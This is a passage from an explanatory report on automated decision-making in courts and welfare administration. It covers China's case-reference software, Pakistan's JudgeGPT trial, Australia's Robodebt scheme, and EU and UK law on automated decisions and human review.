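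The programme centres on the Same Type Case Reference system, which uses software to find and analyse similar earlier cases and to draft judgments. In an invented example, a man sues a former friend for 50,000 yuan that he says was a loan. He has a record of the bank transfer but no written agreement. The friend says the money repaid an older debt. The software finds 40 similar disputes, in 36 of which the court ordered repayment, and drafts an order to repay. The judge has heard both men and believes the friend, so the draft conflicts with the judge's own view of the case.

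Software that can find the 40 cases can also compare them with the judge's ruling and flag the ruling if it departs from their pattern. The technique is not unique to China, since Brazil's Resolution 615 treats the detection of such departures as low risk. A flag can help because the judge may have overlooked an important precedent, and people with the same facts should get the same result. An unusual ruling could also be a sign of bribery.

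The effect changes if the judge has to justify every departure from the software's suggestion. Suppose that, left to herself, she would depart from it in ten cases out of 100. She is certain about four of them, and in the other six she leans towards a different result but can see both sides. Each departure now means an hour of writing and perhaps a question from a superior, while agreeing takes no extra time. She may well justify the four and give way in the six. Her departure rate would then fall from 10 per cent to 4 per cent, and the software would have determined the outcome of six of the rulings she signs, though nobody ordered her to follow it.

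A defender of the system could point out that judges in many countries already have to explain why they depart from precedent, and having to give reasons often improves a decision. But a precedent has authority because of the reasons a court gave for it, and 36 results out of 40 are only a count. In the loan dispute, the judge departs from the usual result because of which man she believed, and the other 40 cases contain no evidence about either of them.

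The effect of the justification also depends on who reads it. The losing party can challenge it on appeal if it appears in the judgment, but if it goes only to the judge's superior, it mainly puts pressure on the judge to accept the suggestion. A court could reduce that pressure by also requiring judges who accept the suggestion to say which facts make the earlier cases comparable. This would slow them down, so an overloaded court might not want to do it.

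In 2022 China's Supreme People's Court issued an opinion that AI may not replace judges. The opinion rules out a court without judges, but it would not by itself prevent the six changed outcomes, because a judge signed every ruling. To see whether the software is changing decisions, researchers would need the rate of departures before and after a court adopted it.

Claims about Chinese courts also need more caution than claims about Brazil. Ferrari has observed Brazil's system as a judge, but she and her co-authors rely on public documents and secondary literature for China. They report that Chinese courts use software in some contexts to find cases, draft judgments and offer automated services to the public. They also mention local "robojudges" and a national AI model that "promises relief" to judges, lawyers and the public. That promise isn't evidence that the model has provided relief,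 and Estonia's experience is a good reason to check what a reported robot judge does. China has more than 3,000 basic-level courts, ranging from well-equipped city courts to county courts that are very short of resources, so a demonstration in a well-equipped court is weak evidence of what happens in a poor one.

### The JudgeGPT trial in Pakistan

Pakistan uses less AI in its courts than Brazil or China but has much better evidence of its effects. At the end of 2024, Pakistan had 2.26 million pending cases, about 82 per cent of them in the trial courts. Mehmood and colleagues worked with the judiciary to build JudgeGPT, an assistant for trial judges that happens to share its name with Ferrari's article. They tested it in a randomised trial with 1,559 judges from 118 courts, roughly half of the country's trial judges.

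JudgeGPT is a chatbot that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 models and, like Nevada's system, works from a legal database. It searches more than 128,000 rulings and 943 statutes by keyword, draws on the ten best-matching passages and cites them in footnotes that the judge can open. The footnotes make its answers easier to check, although a keyword search for "wrong colours" alone could miss a useful ruling on "defective printing".

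The researchers divided the judges into three groups at random:

| Group | Judges | JudgeGPT | Course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | Six 90-minute evening classes on using JudgeGPT, with practical assignments |
| Access only | 180 | Yes | A general course on technology and law |
| Control | 182 | No | The same general course |

Targeted training greatly increased judges' use of the tool. After 40 weeks, judges who received it had logged in nearly 60 times on average and sent more than 200 prompts. Those who had access but took only the general course had logged in about 20 times and sent fewer than 50, and their attitudes to AI changed less. These results seem to support Brazil's decision to make training compulsory, though a short lecture might not have the same effect as six evening classes with homework.

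The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* says that most of the gains disappear without training. The trial supports this for use and attitudes but could not test it for the number of cases resolved, because the court records end in December 2024 and the group given access without training started in February 2025.

### Where the 1,848 extra cases come from

The court records count cases by district, not by judge. Mehmood and colleagues therefore compared districts by the share of judges they had assigned to the first round of training, in March 2024. They tested whether districts with a larger share had a greater increase in output over their own earlier years.

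The estimate implies that a district where about 20 per cent of judges had the training, the median share, resolved 1,848 more cases a year than it would have with none. That is 6.3 per cent of the average district's total of roughly 29,200. With 6.7 per cent of judges trained, the estimated increase is 616 cases a year. The result held when the researchers left out one region at a time and when they reshuffled the assignments 1,000 times to see how often chance alone would produce it.

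Even so, the effect is surprisingly large given how little the trained judges used JudgeGPT. If a fifth of the judges in an average district had the training and carried ordinary caseloads, they would together resolve about 5,840 cases a year. To account for all 1,848 extra cases, each would have had to resolve about 32 per cent more. They sent JudgeGPT only about five prompts a week, while the average judge in the trial decided 115 cases a month. Such an increase is possible if judges reused one good template for dozens of nearly identical cases, but some of it may have had another cause.

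The way the trial ran is one possible explanation. The researchers assigned judges at random, but the number of trained judges in a district presumably also depended on how many had volunteered, and districts with many keen volunteers might have been improving in other ways. The comparison groups also changed during the year. The trial's analysis plan, also called *Courts of Tomorrow* (2024), shows that 492 judges in the first control group were due to get JudgeGPT that September. A district with many early trainees probably had many late ones too, so the estimate may attribute some of the late trainees' work to the early ones. Later years of court records should help settle this.

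Judges who had the training did not report spending more hours on research or administration, and Mehmood and colleagues take this as evidence that they weren't simply working harder. But a judge who resolved 32 per cent more cases without working longer would spend about 24 per cent less time on each one. The records don't show whether she saved that time on typing, which would leave nobody worse off, or by reading less of the file, which may harm some parties.

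The paper also estimates that JudgeGPT saved about $38.50 for every dollar spent on it. This estimate values the extra cases at what it would cost to pay more judges to resolve them, so it is only as reliable as the number of extra cases.

### Whether the rulings got better

One of Mehmood and colleagues' two main checks on quality was the number of appeals per 1,000 resolved cases, which fell very slightly where more judges had the training. The decline is too small and uncertain to count as an improvement, but it offers some reassurance that the extra rulings were not obviously worse. These appeals went to another judge within the same trial-court system. Higher courts can take years to review cases, so it is too early to know how many of the rulings they will overturn.

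For the second check, a GPT model compared each judge's rulings from before the training period with his or her rulings from after it. It rated the later ruling better in 59 per cent of comparisons for judges with targeted training and in 42 per cent for the control group. If nothing had changed, the later rulings should have been rated better about half the time, so part of the gap may come from weaker later rulings in the control group.

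Two experienced Pakistani lawyers rated a sample of the same pairs without knowing which ruling was which. Their combined ratings matched the model's about 71 per cent of the time, and the two lawyers agreed with each other 73 per cent of the time, so the model was roughly as good a guide to a lawyer's opinion as another lawyer. But the ratings concern how well a ruling presents the facts and argues the law. A ruling that omitted a key witness could still read very well, as the £9,000 judgment for the broken wrist would have. The judges also supplied the rulings themselves, as coursework, and may have picked good ones.

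In Telkom University's *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026), Zeleznikow, an outside expert, accepts that the judges can deal with more cases more quickly but says it is less clear "whether what you call the quality of justice is better". That seems right, because although the trial found no sign of harm, its measures would miss several kinds of harm.

### What the judges asked for

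The chat logs are the most direct evidence of how much decision-making the judges delegated. In nearly 60 per cent of prompts, judges asked for information, such as an explanation of a legal concept. In about a fifth, they had apparently reached a conclusion and wanted help with the text. In another fifth, they asked the tool to assess what the right decision was, supply the reasoning or write an opinion with little input from them. The researchers call this last use "substantive AI delegation".

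Each judge with the training sent more than 200 prompts over 40 weeks, so a fifth comes to about one such request a week. Pakistan's Supreme Court had told judges to check JudgeGPT's references and preserve human oversight, and the classes had warned against relying on it uncritically. JudgeGPT's standing instructions, which the paper reprints, told it to help with "all" of a judge's work and to cite only the cases it had been given. They did not tell it to refuse when a judge asked who should win.

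Researchers also can't tell from a prompt what happened next. One judge might ask for the right decision to test a view she already holds, and another because she has not read the file. Targeted training seems to have led judges to decide first and ask for text afterwards more often, and to ask fewer open-ended legal questions, where the model is more likely to invent an answer. This is encouraging because it suggests that a court can influence the division of labour by teaching judges how to use the tool. But the researchers measured the effect soon after the classes, and a judge's habits might change over several years with a heavy caseload.

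The Decoder notes that JudgeGPT ran on an older model and expects current models to produce larger gains. Newer models would probably make fewer errors, but a judge who rarely finds a mistake has less reason to keep checking the tool's work.

Researchers could test whether judges reason less after years with a tool like JudgeGPT by giving both trial groups the same unfamiliar file without any AI and comparing how many of the important issues they find. It would be hard to find judges for the comparison who had not also been using AI. Before the trial, only about a quarter of participants knew any language model. By the follow-up survey, 55 per cent of the control group called themselves frequent users of generative AI, although the courts had not given them JudgeGPT.

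## Robodebt: automated debts in Australia and the appeals that did not stop them

Unlike most of the court tools described so far, which run on language models, the Australian scheme Robodebt used a fixed rule and no machine learning to recover overpaid welfare benefits. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports that between July 2015 and November 2019 the scheme raised 1.73 billion Australian dollars in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. A government agency, not a court, ran the scheme. Hundreds of people won appeals to an independent tribunal, but the agency kept using the rule.

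### How the averaging worked

The Department of Human Services paid benefits through an office called Centrelink. Each fortnight's benefit depended on what the person earned in that fortnight, so people had to report their earnings every two weeks. The tax office's records showed only what an employer had paid someone over the whole year.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people involved in the scheme, describes how the department checked the income people had reported against their annual income. The department divided the annual income by 26, the number of fortnights in a year, and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the department inferred that the person had under-reported and invited them to show otherwise. If they did not, it demanded the money back.

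Suppose a shop assistant earns $26,000 from July to December, the first half of the Australian tax year, then loses her job and claims benefits until June. She correctly reports earning nothing while on benefits. To keep the sums simple, assume the benefit is $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100 that fortnight.

| Per fortnight | July to December (13 fortnights) | January to June (13 fortnights) |
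|---|---|---|
| Real earnings | $2,000 | $0 |
| Averaged earnings | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she received | $0 | $500 |
| Benefit due on the averaged figure | Not relevant, as she made no claim | $50 |
| Supposed overpayment | $0 | $450 |

She owes nothing, but averaging produces a debt of 13 × $450 = $5,850, which a 10 per cent penalty of the kind the department charged would raise to $6,435. The average also understates her earnings from July to December, but she claimed no benefits then, so that error does not reduce the false debt.

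Averaging is reliable only for people whose pay hardly changes during the year, and many people on benefits have irregular work. Professor Whiteford, who analysed the scheme for the public inquiry, points out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that averaging works particularly badly for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

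That inquiry was the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023). According to a summary of its findings released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, averaging was legitimate if other evidence showed that the person's income had been steady. Officers had used it fairly rarely before Robodebt, usually with the recipient's agreement. The department's own analysis in 2014 found that just over 95 per cent of averaged debts differed from the amounts staff calculated by hand. Some of those differences may have been small, but officials had good reason to doubt the method before the scheme began. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare law, also advised that year that averaged debts might not comply with it.

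### From checking with employers to asking the recipient

Before Robodebt, officers reviewed discrepancies by hand and could ask an employer when it had paid someone. A single reply from the shop would have cleared the shop assistant. But these checks took time and burdened employers, and officials promoted the new process partly as a way to relieve employers of that burden.

Under Robodebt, the recipient had to find the evidence. The department went back as far as the 2010–11 tax year, so someone who received a letter in 2016 might need payslips from a café that had closed five years earlier. The recipient could not stop the process simply by denying the debt, as an Estonian debtor facing a payment order can.

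In an early test of the process on 2,600 recipients in 2015, the department found that about 60 per cent did not respond to its attempts to contact them, a much higher share than the budget had assumed. As with Estonia's payment orders, their silence was weak evidence that they owed anything. Staff drafted a brief on the results for the head of the department, but a manager stopped it.

Robodebt was fully automated for a fairly short time. Staff applied the averages by hand from July 2015, and the online system went live in July 2016. In early 2017, after heavy public criticism, the responsible minister, Alan Tudge, again required a manual step before the system could calculate a debt from averages. The online process also worked so poorly that the department had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff to handle enquiries.

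Adding people did not solve the problem, because the rule stayed the same. Over the next three financial years, the department still used averaging in roughly 52 to 66 per cent of its debt calculations, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's summary. An officer who checks only whether the system divided $26,000 by 26 correctly will approve the shop assistant's debt. Some staff saw the fault, including Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer. She raised her concerns with supervisors in 2016 and wrote to the head of the department in January 2017, but she had no power to change the method.

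### Why winning an appeal changed so little

People could challenge a debt before the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed federal government decisions. On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, set aside one of the debts. He held that averaged tax data was not enough evidence to prove an overpayment. A departmental lawyer reviewed the ruling and found no legal error or grounds for appeal. The department accepted the result in that case but kept averaging other people's incomes.

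Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews, admitted to the Royal Commission that she had never read this ruling (The New Daily, *Official never read key robodebt ruling*, 2023). The department's procedures dealt mainly with individual cases, and it had no system for noticing that several tribunal members had rejected the same method for the same reason.

The tribunal had two tiers. The first did not publish its welfare rulings, but an appeal to the second would have made the cases public. Recipients who had won had no reason to appeal, which left any appeal to the department. The department accepted its losses, so the rulings against it stayed out of public view.

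The next recipient therefore had little chance of learning that someone with the same kind of debt had won. The tribunal member hearing her case might not know either, because the department did not tell the tribunal about its earlier losses. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that tribunal members were not satisfied with averaged debts in 431 cases but accepted averaging in 114, or about one in five, although the method was the same.

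Even the 431 cases are only about one for every 1,000 people with an unlawful debt. The debts averaged roughly $4,000, a lot for someone on benefits but little compared with the cost of a lawyer. Many people presumably paid because they trusted the government's figures or could not find their old payslips. Appeals cannot keep up if each successful one cancels a single debt while the system issues thousands more.

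Officials suggested that they had decided not to appeal in order to spare recipients a second hearing. That concern is reasonable in an ordinary case, but the Royal Commission doubted that it was the real motive here. The department could have promised a recipient that she would keep her money whatever the result, and then asked the second tier to settle the legal question for everyone.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates government agencies, was in a better position to examine the whole scheme. In April 2017 he reported that it was operating consistently with the law. He had relied heavily on an assurance from the Department of Social Services. According to the Royal Commission, the department's officials had at first withheld the 2014 legal advice from him, then sent it with a false explanation.

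The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded in 2026 that one of those officials, Serena Wilson, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It also found that Mark Withnell, of the Department of Human Services, had intentionally misled other officials while the original proposal for cabinet was being prepared. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four people it investigated. It did not refer Wilson or Withnell to prosecutors, because the admissible evidence could not prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

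### The court case that ended it

In February 2019 a recipient named Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court. The department recalculated it within days and tried to avoid a ruling on whether averaging was lawful, but a ruling was harder to avoid in the next case.

Deanna Amato, a local government employee, had received a student allowance in 2012. The department claimed that she owed $2,754 and sent its letters to an old address. When she did not reply, it added a penalty and seized her tax refund, according to Victoria Legal Aid, which brought her case. She sued in June 2019. The government cut the debt to $1.48 that September, but the case continued, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

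The same month, the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that aspects of the averaging process did not comply with welfare law. On 19 November an internal email told staff to stop claiming debts based on averaged earnings, according to Pro Bono Australia. The government then conceded Amato's case shortly before the hearing. In orders quoted in The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in Federal Court*, the court stated that the decision-maker "could not have been satisfied that a debt was owed" in the amount claimed.

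Carney had said much the same two years and eight months earlier. Like his ruling, the orders in Amato's case concerned one person's debt, but a public court made them, after the government had failed to end the case quietly. Lawyers had also filed a class action on 19 November, so the government could no longer expect to deal with the debts one at a time.

The class action had about 648,000 members, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement for the failures*, though only some were due a payment. A timeline in The Conversation gives the sum that the government agreed to repay. After the Royal Commission's report, the lawyers appealed against the first settlement and negotiated a second. The Federal Court approved the second settlement on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Garbutt-Young's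 *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* gives the number of claimants.

| Settlement | What the government agreed to pay | Who was covered |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed in November 2020, approved in June 2021 | $751 million in repaid debts, plus $112 million in interest, including legal costs | A class of about 648,000, of whom some were due money |
| Agreed in September 2025, approved in June 2026 | $475 million in further compensation | About 125,000 registered claimants |

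The second settlement averages $3,800 for each registered claimant. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) puts the total at $548.5 million, which presumably includes legal and administrative costs. It also warned that people would receive nothing unless they registered by 6 March 2026, so anyone who missed the letter lost out again.

The government expected Robodebt to save $4.77 billion. The Royal Commission estimated that it saved about $406 million and cost about $971 million, a net loss of $565 million. Later compensation brings the loss to more than $1 billion. The Royal Commission also heard from the mothers of two young men who died by suicide after the government pursued them for debts under the scheme.

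### How far the comparison with courts goes

The Department of Human Services claimed the money, judged the evidence and collected the debt. Courts normally separate those roles, and judges have no savings target to meet. Courts also usually sit in public, and higher courts' rulings bind lower courts. A court that used a rule as bad as averaging would probably have discovered the problem sooner.

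That protection is weaker for small claims, which seldom reach a higher court. A lender with 10,000 similar cases could also do as the department did and give in to the few borrowers who fight while collecting from the rest, even if a machine had made the same mistake in every case. Rights to challenge an automated decision, such as those in European law, have the same weakness if each person has to use them alone, as do Nevada's appeals against AI-drafted rulings.

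Robodebt also departed from the path that the slippery-slope argument predicts, in which the department would have begun with small debts and worked up to large ones. The department took a method that officers had used occasionally and applied it to hundreds of thousands of people almost at once. Its power to collect debts then grew. In 2018 it extended interest charges on the debts, and the minister then in charge approved a plan to stop debtors from leaving the country, although nobody had established that the debts were lawful.

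### What Australia has changed

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme made 57 recommendations. The Australian Government, which counted 56, accepted all of them outright or in principle. The commission recommended publishing first-tier tribunal rulings on welfare that reach significant legal conclusions and bringing such rulings to the attention of senior officials. These measures would make it harder for an agency to overlook a ruling against it, but the agency could still continue as before. A stricter rule would require an agency that repeatedly loses on the same legal point either to appeal or to stop the practice.

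The Royal Commission also asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. Agencies would have to tell people in plain language that they use automation, offer a clear way to seek review, and publish their rules and algorithms so independent experts could examine them. A separate body would monitor and audit the systems.

Reform has been slow. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated decision-making reform* describes a public consultation that ran from November 2024 to January 2025. In July 2026 the government gave the Attorney-General the job of developing a framework for federal agencies, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

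Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill on 7 September, according to her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026). The bill would require transparency, human oversight and rights of review, and would put the Royal Commission's two main recommendations on automation into law, as The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reports. A bill from an independent member has little chance of passing without the government's support. Chaney had argued in April that new systems in aged care and disability services leave staff little room to override a computer's decision.

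Some narrower rules already exist. OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), from the office that drafts federal legislation, states that a system needs express legal authority to make an administrative decision under an act. Officials must consult the Attorney-General's Department before they ask for such a power. This consultation might have exposed Robodebt's legal problem early if officials had described the scheme honestly. From 10 December 2026, privacy policies must include key details about automated decisions, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Automated Decision Making* (2025). The shop assistant could then learn that a computer had been involved, but she might not learn that it had divided her income by 26.

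Publishing the rule itself would help more, because a welfare lawyer could see the flaw in it within minutes. Even that might not be enough, since critics were publicly attacking the averaging by the end of 2016 and the department kept using it for almost three more years. The audit body that the Royal Commission proposed could monitor such a system, but the recommendation does not mention a power to switch it off.

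## The legal right to a human decision

European law restricts automated decisions whether or not anyone has shown a particular decision to be wrong. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly serious way. A court order to pay 900 euros clearly has legal effects.

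The article allows three exceptions:

- The decision is necessary for a contract between the person and the organisation.
- EU or national law authorises the decision and protects the person's rights and interests.
- The person explicitly consents.

Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the credit agency involved, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), read the same minimum into the exception for decisions that a law authorises. It also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can break it even if nobody complains. That would have mattered in Robodebt, where very few people challenged their debts.

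Article 22 would allow a legislature to pass a law letting a machine decide disputes like the menu case, as long as the loser could then get a person to intervene. So the "right to a human decision" is often a right to human intervention after a machine has decided.

Article 22 is also stricter about sensitive data, including health data, which an automated decision may use only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest. Assessing personal injury damages, Sir Geoffrey Vos's favourite candidate for automation, depends on medical records, so in the EU it would be legally harder to automate than a claim for an unpaid invoice.

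Article 22 of the GDPR protects only individuals, so a company that loses a case decided by a machine cannot rely on it. The GDPR also bars data protection authorities from supervising courts in their judicial work, so a litigant who thinks a court has broken Article 22 would normally have to persuade another court.

### When a score counts as the decision

In SCHUFA, a lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after the agency gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase some that she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It also said that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

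If that defence had worked, OQ would have had nobody to ask about the score, because the lender that made the decision generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated it, and SCHUFA had officially decided nothing. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The CJEU rejected the defence and held that a score with such a determining role is itself a decision under Article 22. Otherwise companies could avoid the article by having one firm calculate the score and another give the applicant the answer.

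Verfassungsblog (2023), a German site on constitutional law, found it less clear that a credit score is a decision and noted how much the CJEU relied on the German court's description of how lenders used the score. Different evidence on that point could have changed the result.

### A judge who signs the draft

Suppose a court's system drafts rulings in small claims, and judges sign 97 out of 100 without changes. Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, the drafts play a determining role, so each draft is arguably the decision itself and falls under Article 22 even though a judge signs it. Instructing judges to check the drafts would then not be enough, and the court would need a law that authorises automated decisions and protects the parties.

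But a judge who signs 97 of 100 drafts gives weaker evidence of relying on them than a bank's loan officer would by approving scores at the same rate. The loan officer may know little about an applicant beyond the score, whereas the judge has a file and perhaps two witnesses. If she had already decided that the café owner complained in time, and the draft agreed, she did not rely on the draft much.

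The CJEU was also concerned about a gap in protection when two companies are involved. A court that runs its own system is responsible for both the draft and the ruling, so there is less need to treat the draft as a separate decision. A litigant could argue instead that the ruling itself was solely automated because the judge's review was a formality. Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 support this argument. They require more than a token review, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result.

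SCHUFA does not settle the question for judges. Its reasoning fits a judge who approves sixty drafts a day without opening the files much better than one who reads each file first. It is also more useful if an outside company supplies the drafts and the court can't explain how the system produced them.

### What the person must be told

In a second credit case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month because of an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the Austrian court, the information she later received suggested that her credit was very good, which could hardly explain the refusal.

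The CJEU held in February 2025 that a woman whose credit was assessed automatically had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court's press release on the case, adds that it could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims a trade secret has to show the protected information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much she may see. National law may not impose a general rule that denies access to trade secrets.

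A good explanation of a Robodebt decision would have been short: "We divided your yearly income by 26 and compared the result with what you reported each fortnight." The shop assistant could have seen the mistake at once.

Explaining a language model's draft is harder, because its stated reasons may not be what produced the result. Varying the data is a more promising way to find out what did. In the menu case, the court could run the system several times with the record of the phone call and several times without it. If the result never changed, the record probably didn't affect it, even if the written reasons discussed the call. The litigant might not be able to demand this test, because national law may limit her access to such information to protect judicial proceedings.

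### Courts under the EU's AI Act

Article 22 deals with decisions, while the EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates the systems that help to make them. The Act lists as high-risk any AI system intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, and apply the law to concrete facts. In the copy of the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the listing also covers similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, including arbitration. *Recital 61* in the same copy gives the reasons as possible bias, errors and opacity. It also states that final decision-making must remain human-driven, but recitals explain a law without imposing duties of their own.

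High-risk systems are allowed, but the supplier has to manage risks, test the system, document it and build in logging. Article 14, which Vos quoted to Scottish judges, requires the system to be designed so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop it. A court that uses the system must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These rules set no minimum time per case, so a drafting tool could meet the design rules and still be used by a judge who has eight minutes for each file.

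The Act exempts a system that would otherwise be on the list if it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision and does one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already finished, prepare for an assessment, or detect departures from earlier decisions without replacing or influencing a finished human assessment unless a person properly reviews it. A system that profiles people is never exempt. According to Mishcon de Reya, suppliers decide for themselves whether a system qualifies, but they have to document their reasoning and register the system.

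*Administration of justice and democratic processes*, from the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, gives worked examples for courts. They suggest the following results if courts or arbitration bodies in the EU used these tools:

| Tool | Likely treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Salme (Estonia) | Not high-risk | Transcribes hearings without analysing them |
| Krat (Estonia) | Not high-risk | Removes personal data from judgments |
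| Athos (Brazil) | Probably exempt if it only groups cases | Prepares for a later assessment |
| A tool that screens applications to appeal | High-risk if it recommends refusing them | Makes a substantive assessment |
| Learned Hand | High-risk when it drafts rulings | Applies law to facts |
| The AAA's AI arbitrator | High-risk | Does similar work in arbitration |

The Service Desk says that a system that generates small claims decisions or payment orders is too close to the final decision to qualify for an exemption. Its phrase "(draft) decisions" leaves it unclear whether the example includes decisions that no person approves. *Keynote speech by the Master of the Rolls* (Vos, 2025), a lecture at Durham University, notes that the listing as worded may cover only systems that advise judges, though Vos would find it surprising if it left out the decisions themselves.

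Of the tools that the Service Desk does not treat as high-risk, the most worrying is one that builds a timeline from the evidence. The Service Desk's reason is that the tool organises material without evaluating it or drawing conclusions. But choosing which events to include involves some judgement about what matters, and a timeline could leave out the phone call in the menu case just as a summary could. The Service Desk says that tools that summarise hearing transcripts or select the key arguments could count as high-risk, whereas Brazil's Resolution 615 treats supervised summaries as low-risk.

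A supplier also can't avoid the rules by splitting one drafting system into parts that each look harmless. If a product groups similar cases, searches earlier rulings and suggests text for the judgment, the Service Desk assesses these functions together. It is less clear how the rules would apply if a court bought the parts from three companies and connected them itself.

Another exemption that seems helpful would let a tool compare a judge's finished draft with the file and point out facts the draft doesn't address, provided it doesn't suggest how to resolve them. The tool could flag the missing phone call after the judge had formed her own view, so a machine's first answer would not influence her.

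Some systems fall outside the Act. Cuatrecasas, a Spanish law firm, reports that the Commission's draft guidelines exclude tools that lawyers use for their clients, because they do not act for a court. The Act also generally excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so it would probably not have covered Robodebt's averaging. Article 22 of the GDPR applies to automated processing of any kind, including this kind.

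All these classifications are provisional. The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) in May. Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, points out that such guidelines are not binding and that only the CJEU can interpret the law authoritatively.

The main duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for standalone systems, which would include most court tools. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) generally exempts systems already in use on the start date unless their design later changes significantly. But suppliers and users of systems meant for public authorities must take steps to comply, so a court could not rely on this exemption indefinitely.

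The Omnibus also softened the duty to train staff. Courts and other users must support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee any particular level. This makes training for judges harder to enforce, although a separate rule will still require overseers of high-risk systems to be competent.

### What Britain changed in 2025

The United Kingdom kept its own version of Article 22 after leaving the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with four articles that allow most automated decisions. An organisation no longer has to fit each of these decisions into one of the three exceptions, but it must tell people about significant automated decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The stricter approach still applies to decisions that use sensitive data, so automated injury awards would face tighter limits than automated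 decisions in invoice disputes.

Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act does not define "meaningful". It requires organisations to consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision, and it lets ministers specify by regulation what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

A judge who reads the menu file and rewrites half the draft is clearly meaningfully involved, and a clerk who presses "approve all" clearly isn't. The judge with sixty drafts is somewhere in between. If ministers decided that signing a draft was enough as long as the file was available, her rulings would no longer count as automated, and the parties would lose the Act's right to ask for human intervention. They would then have less protection than if nobody had reviewed the drafts. The EU rule has the same weakness, but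 litigants can cite SCHUFA to argue against it. British courts may consider that judgment but don't have to follow it, because the CJEU gave it after Brexit.

The 2025 Act regulates the use of personal data and does not authorise anyone to replace judges with machines. As Vos has said, that would take separate legislation. He considers the right to a human judicial decision "deeply entrenched in our constitutional settlement". The need for legislation protects people from a quiet administrative change, but offers less protection against a government with a majority in Parliament, which could pass the necessary law.

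### Could a machine be an independent tribunal?

A British law of that kind would also have to respect the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds the UK and every EU country. Article 6 guarantees a fair and public hearing before "an independent and impartial tribunal established by law".

In his Durham lecture, Vos argued that a machine probably should not count as an independent tribunal. Its programming and training determine its answers, so he thinks it can only imitate independence. He conceded that upbringing and education shape human judges too, and he gave more weight to a machine's inability to feel empathy or show mercy, qualities he thinks people value in a judge. He also said he could see both sides, and he has since acknowledged that others disagree with him.

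His argument about mercy does not fit Article 6 very well, because a judge can be unforgiving and still be independent. When the European Court of Human Rights assesses independence, it considers factors such as how judges are appointed, how long they serve and what protects them from outside pressure.

A better objection under those criteria is that somebody has to choose, train and update the machine. If a justice ministry could replace the model whenever it disliked the rulings, it would have more control over the court than any minister has over a judge with a secure post. The state is also a party to many cases. A law could reduce this problem by giving control of the system to an independent judicial body and requiring every update to be made public. A machine tribunal might therefore eventually satisfy Article 6 on this point, but Vos's objection about empathy would remain no matter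 who managed the system.

Keeping an appeal to a human judge might also help. The European Court of Human Rights accepts that an administrative body can make a first decision without meeting all of Article 6, if a court with full power to reconsider the case can review it. It has been stricter with ordinary courts. In *De Cubber v Belgium* (1984), it held that an appeal had not made up for the trial judge having earlier investigated the same case. A government might therefore be safer calling machine decisions an administrative stage before court, even if they worked exactly like small-claims judgments. The later appeal would have to cover the facts, which is more than Nevada's courts offer.

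Vos also raised the possibility that, if a machine cannot be a tribunal, judges breach Article 6 whenever machine learning informs their decisions. This seems too broad, because a judge who uses a search tool and then makes up her own mind is still the tribunal. His harder question is whether the law should allow judges "simply to endorse the AI's advice", given the work needed to check it every time.

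### The case against a right to a human

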